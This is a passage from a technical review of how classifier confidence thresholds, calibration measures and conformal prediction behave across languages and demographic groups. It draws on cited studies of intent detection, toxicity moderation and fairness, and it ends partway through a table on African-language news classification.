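Translation could also explain some of the gap. MASSIVE's requests began in English, and stilted translations might lower a model's confidence. Yao and colleagues checked this with 622 requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English. The gap still favored English, and it was larger than in MASSIVE. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the interfaces automated 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points more of the English translations than of the originals. Overall, gpt-6-luna automated 41% of the originals and 75% of the translations.

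Translation into other languages is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But each language had only 31 to 40 of these requests, so the test is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size in any one language, such as Yoruba or Wolof.

### Plotting selective error against automated share

The gap at one threshold could arise because 0.9 is too strict for some languages. To check, an auditor can lower the threshold step by step for each language and plot selective error against automated share at each step.

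In the earlier example, the classifier could decide 80% of English messages with 2% errors, but only 25% of messages in the less-tested language at the same error rate. Changing the threshold for the less-tested language changes both the share decided and the error rate, but no threshold matches the English result on both. If the two languages had the same curve of error rate against share decided, a separate threshold could give them the same share and error rate.

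In the smaller sample, the lowest threshold that kept gpt-6-luna's selective error at or below 5% was 0.52 in English, 0.44 in Turkish and 0.94 in Albanian. A shared threshold of 0.9 was much stricter than necessary in Turkish and slightly too loose in Albanian.

Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold for 5% selective error. They fitted each threshold on half of the 1,000 requests and applied it to the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits.

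| Interface | English automated share | Average of 50 other languages | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 57.8% | 40.5% | 17.3 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 18.0 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% | 18.9 points |

Selective error on the new requests averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, although about half of the fitted thresholds missed the 5% target. English's lead here is larger than the paired gap, partly because it also reflects lower accuracy in other languages. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, translating every request into English first reduced the paired gap to about 1 point, but English still led at the 5% target.

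### Calibration and ranking are separate tests

A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of decisions:

ECE = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

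Auditors who check only ECE could miss the gap in automated share between languages. For gpt-6-luna, no language's ECE differed from the English figure by more than 1.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically detectable. Yet the model's automated share was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English. The model could be about equally well calibrated in two languages and still be much less confident in one of them.

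Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling confidence, for instance with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve from old confidences to new ones. Suppose a classifier makes four decisions, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and only the first and third are correct. Its average confidence is 0.875, but its accuracy is 50%. Rescaling the confidences to 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 lowers the average to 0.50. The wrong second decision still ranks above the correct third one, so no threshold can accept both correct decisions without also accepting a wrong one.

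The same holds for any conversion g that always rises with confidence. A decision with confidence c passes a threshold τ exactly when g(c) passes g(τ). The new scores therefore give the same choices of which messages to automate, the same curve of selective error against automated share, and the same AUROC.

Rescaling confidence scores separately for each language can still change which cases the classifier handles automatically at a shared threshold. If a Swahili score of 0.70 becomes 0.90 after rescaling, a shared threshold of 0.90 automates the same Swahili cases as a threshold of 0.70 on the original scores. The operator has in effect set a separate threshold for Swahili, with the same limits as any other group threshold.

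A model's confidence can be worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in one language than in another, even when its calibration is no worse. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian and in Indonesia's regional languages. Jev's calibration error was lower in the regional languages on the two sentiment datasets and not significantly different on the emotion dataset. But on all three datasets, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the regional languages, so each abstention prevented fewer errors.

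An audit should report a measure of ranking alongside ECE, as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) recommends.

### How much a model can answer at its English error rate

Grimbly turns ranking quality into a practical measure called coverage-to-match-risk. It is the largest share of questions that a model can answer in a language, most confident first, while its error rate stays at or below its error rate on all English questions. If r(L, k) is the error rate on the most confident share k of questions in language L, the measure is

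C(L) = the largest k for which r(L, k) ≤ r(English, 100%).

The value is the share of questions in the language that the model can answer while doing no worse than in English, so a value of 40% means it has to defer the other 60%.

Grimbly applied the measure to seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 500 exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. Average accuracy was about 35% in the African languages and about 69% in English.

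The models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions at their English error rate, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 10.4%. The share was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most languages. The models got about 31% of the English questions wrong, so an operator who wanted an error rate of 5% could have automated even less.

Low accuracy explains part of this result. If a model would get only 35% of all the questions right, and 69% of the answers it chooses to give must be right, it can answer at most about half of the questions, even if its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Grimbly calculated this ceiling for each model and found an average of 50.8%. Imperfect ranking accounts for the rest of the fall, from 50.8% to 7.6%.

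Fitting Platt scaling separately for each model and language cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not raise the share of questions the models could answer, which stayed at 7.5% on the half of the data used for this test.

Calibration also depends on how a system obtains its confidence. Grimbly also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. In English, the stated confidence and the probabilities the models gave to their answers were equally well calibrated, both with an ECE of 0.23. In the African languages, the stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for the probabilities. A developer comparing the two methods only in English would have missed this difference.

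The 7.6% figure is retrospective, because Grimbly chose each threshold using the same answers he scored. A live system would have to choose its threshold beforehand. The measure also becomes stricter as a model's English improves. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate in African languages than the smaller Gemma 2, but could answer only 7% of questions in those languages at its English error rate, against 13% for Gemma 2. An audit that compares models should therefore also use a fixed error target for all of them.

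### Harder questions or weaker confidence?

Confidence ranks answers less well on hard questions in any language, and questions are usually harder for a model in a language it handles less well. The AUROC gap between 0.60 and 0.82 could therefore arise because confidence ranks answers less well in African languages, because the questions are harder, or both. For example, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.74 in English and 0.65 in Arabic for one open model, but the model's accuracy also differed, at 54% in English and 4.5% in Arabic.

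Grimbly tried to determine whether the gap between English and the African languages comes from harder questions or from a smaller share of right answers. He first took the hardest English questions and added easier ones until accuracy matched the African level. The gap almost vanished, because confidence also did a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones on those English questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54. He then discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched. The gap remained, so a smaller share of right answers does not explain it.

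He then compared questions of equal difficulty in English, measured by how often other models got them wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But a question that is easy in English may be hard in Ewe. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. Grimbly concludes that he can't tell from the data whether the remaining gap comes from weaker confidence or harder questions, and recommends reporting both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty.

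The raw gap matters most to an operator who has to set a threshold today, because either cause leaves fewer messages that the classifier can safely decide. The cause matters more for fixing the problem, because a better way of estimating confidence might correct weak ranking, but if the messages are too hard for the model, the operator needs a better classifier.

### Applying an English threshold elsewhere

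Operators often have the most labelled data in English, so they may fit a threshold on English and use it for every language. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this approach with hosted decision models on intent detection, using MASSIVE, and on XNLI, in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each model and task, they fitted a threshold on 250 English decisions to allow 5% errors, then applied it unchanged to twelve languages.

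The table shows four of the models. Each cell lists results for English, then the average for German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, then the average for Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have much less text on the web.

| Model | XNLI: selective error | XNLI: automated share | MASSIVE: selective error | MASSIVE: automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.5% / 9.8% / 9.9% | 63% / 55% / 37% | 3.0% / 2.9% / 2.2% | 47% / 39% / 29% |
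| Perplexity Decider | 4.5% / 10.4% / 13.3% | 93% / 89% / 82% | 1.7% / 1.9% / 2.3% | 59% / 54% / 43% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 2.3% / 11.0% / 17.4% | 70% / 64% / 41% | 3.7% / 4.5% / 5.2% | 81% / 78% / 62% |
| Kev-4B | 5.1% / 12.6% / 22.4% | 78% / 72% / 52% | 6.6% / 8.0% / 11.3% | 49% / 43% / 23% |

On XNLI, the English threshold let through too many errors in other languages. Even in German and French, the six models the researchers could assess had selective error rates of 7.8% to 12.4%, and the same thresholds gave similar results on new sentences. On MASSIVE, errors mostly stayed near the target, but the models automated fewer requests than in English. Jev, for example, automated 46.8% of English requests and 10.8% of Swahili ones. Kev-4B, a small model, did worse on both measures.

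The two tasks probably differ in how much confidence falls when accuracy does. On MASSIVE, the models became less confident in languages they handled less well, so they deferred more messages. On XNLI, their confidence did not fall enough to keep errors out of the answers they gave. Translation may also contribute, because XNLI's labels come from the English originals, and some apparent errors could be cases where translation changed how the sentences relate. Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of task and translation.

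*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* found that thresholds chosen in English can both defer more decisions and let through more errors in another language. For each of 25 models, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English, which automated 85% of decisions on average. In Tamil, the same thresholds automated 80%, and the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%. An operator therefore can't predict from English results whether a threshold will defer too many decisions in another language, let through too many errors, or do both.

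### What may carry over to moderation

The limits of rescaling apply to any classifier, because they follow from the mathematics. Guard models very likely need their thresholds checked in each language too, since English thresholds failed in different ways on different tasks and the hate-speech pipeline sent far more Tamil posts than English ones to review. The sizes of the gaps will probably differ, because a guard model usually chooses between two or three labels instead of 59, and the confidence of its top label can never fall below 0.5 when there are only two.

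A moderation model can do well at one of classification, calibration and ranking but poorly at another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest guards at classifying content, but their confidence was less reliable. It also counted the messages that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. This count is useful in a language audit because a threshold of 0.9 would let all of those errors through. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which cases to review. Another model, Laya, sometimes scored competitively on the quality of its probabilities, but its confidence still ranked its decisions poorly.

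Toxicity may be harder than intent detection for these models. Šuppa and Kopčan scored ten hosted models on ratings of toxicity and related harms in 38 language varieties, but did not test thresholds on this task. The best model scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting each rating's overall frequency. Four scored reliably below 0.

A moderation audit can't copy its labels from English. In the same data, three annotators for each variety rated the same items, and the local toxicity rating differed from the English one in 54% of cases. To calculate a paired gap for moderation, an auditor would need to have native speakers label each version and exclude pairs where the translation is more or less harmful than the original.

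Selective error can also be misleading when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 0.29% of posts are hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, and a classifier confidently calls every post harmless. It automates the decision on every post in every language with a selective error of 0.29%, but catches no hate. A moderation audit should therefore calculate the automated share and the error rate separately for harmful and harmless messages, with enough harmful examples in each language to measure both.

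## Why abstaining more can widen accuracy gaps between groups

When an operator raises the confidence threshold, the decisions a classifier still makes usually become more accurate on average, but they can become less accurate for one group. This happens when the classifier is often confidently wrong about that group, typically because it has learned a shortcut that fails for its members. None of the evidence compares languages. It comes from toxicity classifiers for English comments and from tasks involving photographs, X-rays, pairs of sentences and medical costs.

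### One threshold, two groups

In an invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 messages from each of two groups, and the operator decides to keep only its confident decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions (of which confident) | 900 (800) | 700 (400) |
| Wrong decisions (of which confident) | 100 (20) | 300 (200) |
| Accuracy with no abstention | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of confident decisions | 97.6% | 66.7% |
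| Automated share | 82% | 60% |

Group B's automated decisions become less accurate, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 31 percentage points. An operator who checks only the average would still think the change had worked, because accuracy over both groups rises from 80% to 84.5%.

Group B does not gain the most from abstention, even though it accounts for 300 of the 400 errors. As Jones and colleagues note in a post for the Stanford AI Lab, errors come disproportionately from the group with the lowest accuracy, so removing errors should help that group first. But this reasoning assumes that confidence separates right from wrong predictions equally well in both groups, which is not true here.

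To see what decides the outcome, suppose a classifier makes C right and W wrong decisions in a group. A share s of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones survive the threshold. Then

right decisions ÷ wrong decisions = (s ÷ w) × (C ÷ W).

Accuracy therefore rises only if s is greater than w, meaning the classifier keeps a larger share of its right decisions than of its wrong ones. In group A, it keeps 89% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones, which raises the ratio of right to wrong from 9:1 to 40:1. In group B, it keeps 57% of right decisions and 67% of wrong ones, so the ratio falls from 7:3 to 2:1.

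Abstaining does not always widen the gap. If s were three times w in both groups, accuracy would rise to 96.4% in group A and 87.5% in group B, and the gap would shrink to 9 points.

Accuracy among automated decisions can fall without the classifier making more errors, because abstaining can only remove its errors. In group B, it removes 100 errors but also 300 correct decisions. If reviewers then decided 95% of the deferred messages correctly, final accuracy would be 97.1% in group A and 78% in group B, higher than before in both. But group B would depend on reviewers for 40% of its messages, compared with 18% for group A. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

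### Five datasets with a misleading shortcut

Jones and colleagues tested whether this happens with real classifiers. They used CivilComments and four other datasets in which some feature of the input usually, but not always, goes with the right label, and grouped the examples by feature and true label. They trained standard neural networks to do well on average and measured each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold.

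| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Smallest group in the training data | Accuracy of the worst group as abstention increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photos | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 photos | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Support device, such as a chest drain | 5,467 X-rays with fluid but no device among 112,100 | Mixed |
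| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | 2,446 toxic comments mentioning Christianity among 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | 1,521 pairs with negation where it does follow, among 206,175 | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five. The worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, was usually also the smallest. (On MultiNLI it was instead the pairs with negation words in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.)

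On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell as the classifier abstained more, because the classifier was wrong more often on these photos when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, every group improved, but some improved more than others. When the classifier abstained on half of all pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

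Of the five datasets, CivilComments is the closest to moderation. Comments that mention Christianity are mostly harmless, so classifiers tend to treat the mention as a sign of harmlessness and miss abuse that contains it. The worst group consists of toxic comments that mention Christianity, so every error there is a miss. Accuracy in this group rose and fell as the threshold increased, and it gained no more than 10 points before so few comments were left that the estimates became noisy. Sending more comments to review therefore did little to lower the miss rate among those the classifier still decided.

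Jones and colleagues got similar but slightly worse results with another measure of confidence. They ran each network ten times with random parts switched off and treated stable probabilities as a sign of confidence.

Newer image models show both the harmful pattern and its opposite. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested models that classify a picture by matching it to text descriptions. They measured confidence by how much better the top label matched than the second. With one model on Waterbirds, lowering the target share of pictures classified automatically from 90% to 70% reduced the overall error rate from 37.2% to 34.7%, but raised the worst group's error rate from 73.0% to 78.6%. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six settings such as grass or dim light, the same change cut the same model's error rate in the worst setting from 14.9% to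 5.3%.

Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching the background between land and water changed the model's confidence 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. So the model's confidence came partly from the bird matching its background. Similarly, a toxicity classifier could be confident because a comment mentions a religion, regardless of what the comment says about it.

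### A comparison that ignores groups

Abstaining can raise a group's accuracy, but by less than the same amount of abstention could have. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong decisions but chooses which ones to keep at random, regardless of group.

In the two-group example, the confident decisions include 75% of all right decisions and 55% of all wrong ones. The imaginary classifier keeps those shares in each group, so its accuracy would be 92.5% in group A and 76.1% in group B, and the gap would narrow to about 16 points. With the real threshold, accuracy is 97.6% in group A and 66.7% in group B, a gap of about 31 points.

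They also constructed a best case, named after Robin Hood, which keeps the same totals but divides them to make the groups as equal as possible. In the example, it could keep 550 right and 100 wrong decisions in group A, and 650 right and 120 wrong in group B, for an accuracy of about 84.5% in each. Both this classifier and the one that ignores groups serve only as benchmarks, because building them would require knowing in advance which decisions are right. On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse under the real threshold than under the benchmark that ignores groups.

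### Why starting accuracy matters

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues combined confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. With two labels, they convert the probability p of the chosen label into a confidence of

c = ½ ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

which is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 1.1 at p = 0.9. The margin is c if the decision is right and −c if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ on this scale abstains on every message whose margin lies between −τ and τ. If F(t) is the share of a group's margins at or below t, the accuracy of the remaining decisions is

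A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Raising the threshold removes right and wrong decisions from the middle of the distribution outwards. If f is the density of the margins, accuracy never falls as τ rises exactly when

f(−τ) ÷ F(−τ) ≥ f(τ) ÷ (1 − F(τ)) for every τ ≥ 0.

The left side is the rate at which a slight rise in the threshold removes the remaining wrong decisions, and the right side is the rate at which it removes the remaining correct ones. This applies the rule about surviving shares to one small step at a time.

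Their main theorem concerns margins whose distribution is symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions qualify, as does an even mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these two conditions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy that starts at 50% or more, and never raises accuracy that starts below 50%. Conversely, if raising the threshold never lowers accuracy for any shift of a symmetric distribution that gives a starting accuracy of at least 50%, the distribution must be left-log-concave.

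An example with three groups illustrates the theorem. Each group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold of τ = 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

The third group gets worse, as the theorem predicts. The first two improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. In a related result, Jones and colleagues prove that when two groups' margins have the same symmetric, log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the less accurate group does no better at any threshold than it would under abstention that ignores groups.

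A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still lose accuracy as the classifier abstains more, if its margins do not meet the theorem's conditions. Group B in the first example starts at 70% and loses accuracy for this reason. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups also started above 50%, but they had a long tail of confident errors, and their accuracy first rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues extend the theorem to lopsided distributions only when the lopsidedness reinforces the trend, so a predicted rise still holds if the longer tail is made up of confident correct decisions, and a predicted fall still holds if it is made up of confident errors. They leave open mixed cases like Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

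They also derive a condition that the worst group must meet to keep up with group-blind abstention at every threshold, assuming that both its accuracy and that of the other groups start between 50% and 100%:

f(others, 0) ÷ f(worst, 0) ≤ error rate of others ÷ error rate of worst.

Here f(·, 0) is the density of margins at zero, where the classifier is completely unsure. If the error rate is 30% in the worst group and 10% in the others, these borderline messages must be at least three times as common in the worst group, to match the ratio of error rates. In simulations with normally distributed margins, the worst group fell short of the group-blind benchmark under most settings.

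### Toxic comments that mention an identity

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) examines abstention by the identity a comment mentions. Surana drew 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 of them, and tested it on 20,000. Unlike the groups in Jones and colleagues' study, these identity groups contain both toxic and harmless comments, so their error rates include both misses and false positives.

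With standard training, abstaining on the 30% of comments the classifier was least confident about cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The last four columns of the table show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments mentioning each identity than for comments mentioning none.

| Automated share | Overall error | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
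| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstaining nearly closed the gaps for comments mentioning women and men, and greatly reduced the gap for those mentioning Muslims. But Surana reports that the error rate on comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more however much the classifier abstained, though the table implies a rate of about 12% when the classifier decided 70% of comments automatically.

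The gap between the error rate on comments mentioning white people and the overall error rate shrank from 20 to 11 percentage points, but it grew as a ratio. The error rate on these comments went from between four and five times the overall rate to about 16 times. An operator who advertised an error rate below 1% would greatly understate the rate for these comments.

The test set had few comments about each identity group: 276 mentioned white people, 247 Muslims, 146 Black people, 129 gay or lesbian people and 83 Jewish people. The groups for Christians, women and men had 474 to 566 comments each, while 18,217 comments mentioned no identity. If 70% of the comments mentioning white people remained after abstention, an error rate of 12% would amount to about 23 errors, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. That estimate is precise enough to establish a gap with the overall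 rate of 0.75%, but not to measure small changes from one threshold to the next.

Surana attributes the remaining errors to confident mistakes that pass the threshold. One harmless comment, "His skin is white like the Clintons", got a toxicity score of 0.91, but only 0.5% of the harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 0.9, which is probably a single comment. Surana's other four examples of harmless comments scored between 0.65 and 0.88, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have deferred them. Many of the errors left after strict abstention may therefore have been toxic comments that the classifier confidently called harmless, but Surana does not report misses and false positives separately.

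The study also tried a separate threshold for each identity, but for labelling comments "toxic" rather than for abstaining. Using a validation set, Surana chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought each identity's error rate closest to the rate for comments mentioning no identity. On the test set, the gap for comments mentioning white people barely changed, from 19.9 to 19.7 points. It shrank slightly for Christians and men, but grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women.

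Surana argues that no cut-off can separate the groups' toxic comments from harmless ones that score just as high. The AUROC of the toxicity scores supports this, since it was 0.94 over all comments but only 0.76 among those mentioning white people. The small validation groups probably contributed too, because a cut-off fitted to a few hundred comments may not suit others. The experiment does not show whether separate confidence thresholds would have helped, and it covers only one small model.

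### The same effect when predicting numbers

The problem also occurs in models that predict a quantity. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) studied models of this kind that abstain when their estimated error is large. One predicted the yearly medical costs of 662 women and 338 men. As the model abstained more, its average squared error fell for women and rose for men.

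They reproduced the effect in a simulation in which 90% of cases belong to a majority group. The model predicts the sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, plus random noise. The noise grows with the second input for the majority and shrinks with it for the minority. When the first input is 0.5 and the second is 0, the noise setting is 0.05 for the majority and 0.20 for the minority. When the second input is 1, the values swap. A model that learns one estimate of uncertainty from everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it accepts cases with a low second input, where its predictions for the minority are least reliable.

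When Shah and colleagues based the uncertainty estimate on the first input alone, which affects both groups in the same way, abstaining reduced the error in both groups but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The failure was therefore caused by the measure of uncertainty, not by abstention itself.

Their other results were less uniform. A second type of model, applied to the same medical cost data, got worse for both women and men as it abstained more. On data about crime in 1,994 US communities, abstaining helped both groups. An operator therefore can't assume that abstaining more will hurt the smaller group, and has to measure the effect on each group.

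### When abstaining helps every group

Abstaining reliably raises accuracy in every group if the classifier's confidence is accurate within each one. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this for classifiers with two labels, on the condition that, in every group, each score equals the proportion of messages with that score that are harmful. Each group's accuracy and the precision of its flags then rise with the confidence threshold below which the classifier abstains.

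The reason is simple. If confidence is accurate in a group, messages below a threshold of 0.9 are right less than 90% of the time, and those above it are right at least 90% of the time. Deferring the first set must raise the average. It also guarantees an accuracy of at least 90% in every group, which a shared threshold can't promise when confidence is accurate only overall. Surana's classifier had an overall calibration error of just 0.013, but 0.087 on comments mentioning white people and 0.144 on those mentioning Jewish people. (Calibration error tends to come out too high in small samples, so part of this difference may reflect group size.)

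Abstaining more can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when the classifier's confidence is accurate for each one. Suppose its confidence is 0.99 on half of one group's messages and 0.70 on the rest, while for another group the two values are 0.90 and 0.70. If those confidences are accurate, the classifier is right on 84.5% of the first group's messages and 80% of the second's. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.9, its accuracy on the messages it still classifies is 99% for the first group and 90% for the second. Both groups gain, but the gap doubles from 4.5 to 9 points. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* makes the related point that when an operator applies a cut-off to scores that are perfectly calibrated in each group, the resulting flags can still be right more often for one group than for another.

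The guarantee also does not cover groups defined by the true label, such as toxic comments that mention Christianity. Suppose that, in one language, a classifier gives 900 messages a score of 0.05 and 100 messages a score of 0.60, and that both scores are accurate, so 45 messages in the first set and 60 in the second are harmful. If the classifier never abstains and uses a cut-off of 0.5, it is right 91.5% of the time and misses 45 of the 105 harmful messages. If it abstains below a confidence threshold of 0.9, it decides only the first set and is right 95% of the time, but it misses all 45 harmful messages in that set. That is the same number of misses as before, and the other 60 harmful messages now go to review, so whether speakers of that language are better protected depends on the review.

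### Why a group threshold may not solve the problem

These results are evidence against applying one threshold to everyone and checking only the overall error rate. A shared threshold can lower that rate while making automated decisions worse for the group that already fares worst. The results are weaker evidence for giving that group its own threshold, because a group threshold still relies on the same confidence scores.

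In group B of the first example, the operator can let the classifier decide every message, with 70% accuracy, or only the confident ones, with 66.7% accuracy. No threshold brings the group to 90%. A stricter threshold for group B alone would lower both its accuracy and the share of its messages decided automatically, and the operator could avoid the confident errors only by deferring every message.

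If accuracy rises slowly, as on MultiNLI, a stricter threshold does help, but the classifier has to abstain much more often. The worst group in MultiNLI did not reach 80% accuracy until the classifier was abstaining on most of the data.

A classifier may have low confidence in a poorly covered language, in which case abstention removes many of its errors. But if it relies on a few familiar words or names, it may make errors with high confidence, as the image models did with birds on the wrong background. The tests on intent detection and sentence pairs showed signs of both. Before fitting a threshold for a language, an operator should therefore use labelled messages to check whether raising the threshold keeps a larger share of the right decisions than of the wrong ones. This check should be done separately for harmful and harmless messages.

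## Setting a separate threshold for each group with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a classifier's threshold from labelled examples, with a guarantee that holds even if the classifier's confidence is unreliable. An operator can apply it separately to each language or group, with the same guarantee for each. But the guarantee covers a set of possible labels, not the decisions the classifier makes by itself. Giving every group the guarantee also usually means deferring far more messages from some groups than from others. Most of the tests below use news topics, sentiment, intent detection or pairs of sentences. Only one covers moderation, and it uses English comments.

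### From a score to a set of labels

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier that labels messages harmful or harmless, it has five steps:

1. Collect n labelled messages that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration examples.
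2. Give each one the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate α, such as 0.10, and find the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
4. For a new message, return every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q̂.
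5. If the set holds a single label, act on it. Otherwise, defer the message.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and α is 0.10, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.30. A message that is 85% likely to be harmful gets the set {harmful}, and the system flags it. A message that is 60% likely to be harmful gets both labels, because "harmless" has a probability of 0.40, and the system defers it. With two labels, the procedure amounts to choosing a confidence threshold, here 0.70.

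A very accurate classifier can produce empty sets. If q̂ were 0.20, a label would need a probability of at least 0.80, so the message that is 60% likely to be harmful would get no label. The system would defer this message too, even though the classifier would be wrong less than about 10% of the time if it decided every message.

### Why the guarantee holds

Set coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the true label. Split conformal prediction guarantees set coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new message are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 messages is equally likely. They are exchangeable if they are all random draws from the same traffic.

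The proof is short. Let s* be the new message's score for its true label. The set contains the true label exactly when s* ≤ q̂, which happens exactly when s* is among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely for s*, so

P(the set contains the true label) = k ÷ (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the guarantee is not overly conservative on average.

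The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, though useless ones. In moderation, a useless set contains both labels, so a poor classifier meets the guarantee by deferring most messages.

### How the average can hide a failing group

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all traffic. Suppose 90% of messages are in English and 10% in Swahili. With one threshold for both, set coverage could be 92% in English and 72% in Swahili, for a weighted average of 90%.

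Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, call this balance a conservation law. If p(g) is group g's share of the traffic and ε(g) is its set coverage minus the target, then with a shared threshold and continuous scores,

Σ p(g) × ε(g) = 0.

In the example, the large group makes up 90% of the data and exceeds the target by 2 points, which offsets an 18-point shortfall in the group that makes up the other 10% (0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18). A small group can therefore fall far short of the target while the large group barely exceeds it. More calibration data would not help, because the shortfall comes from the groups' different score distributions, not from chance.

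The remedy is to run the procedure separately on each group's calibration examples. This gives each group g its own q̂(g), and the same proof then applies within the group:

P(the set contains the true label | the message is from group g) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction because it divides the data into separate blocks, like those in Piet Mondrian's paintings. In 2020, Yaniv Romano and three colleagues proposed it as a fairness standard called equalized coverage, under which every protected group should have the same set coverage. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes equalized coverage as a practical compromise, because no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of message without further assumptions about the data.

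### One threshold for sixteen languages

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) compared a pooled threshold with a separate one for each language. One task was to sort news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa into seven topics, and the other was to label tweets in 12 languages as positive, negative or neutral. For each task, they trained one simple model on all the languages that had training data, with short sequences of characters and words as its inputs. They aimed for 90% set coverage and averaged their results over 30 random splits into calibration and test data.

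The pooled threshold reached 90% overall on both tasks but not in every language. The table shows five of the languages from the news task.

| Language | Set coverage with the pooled threshold | Articles deferred with the language's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
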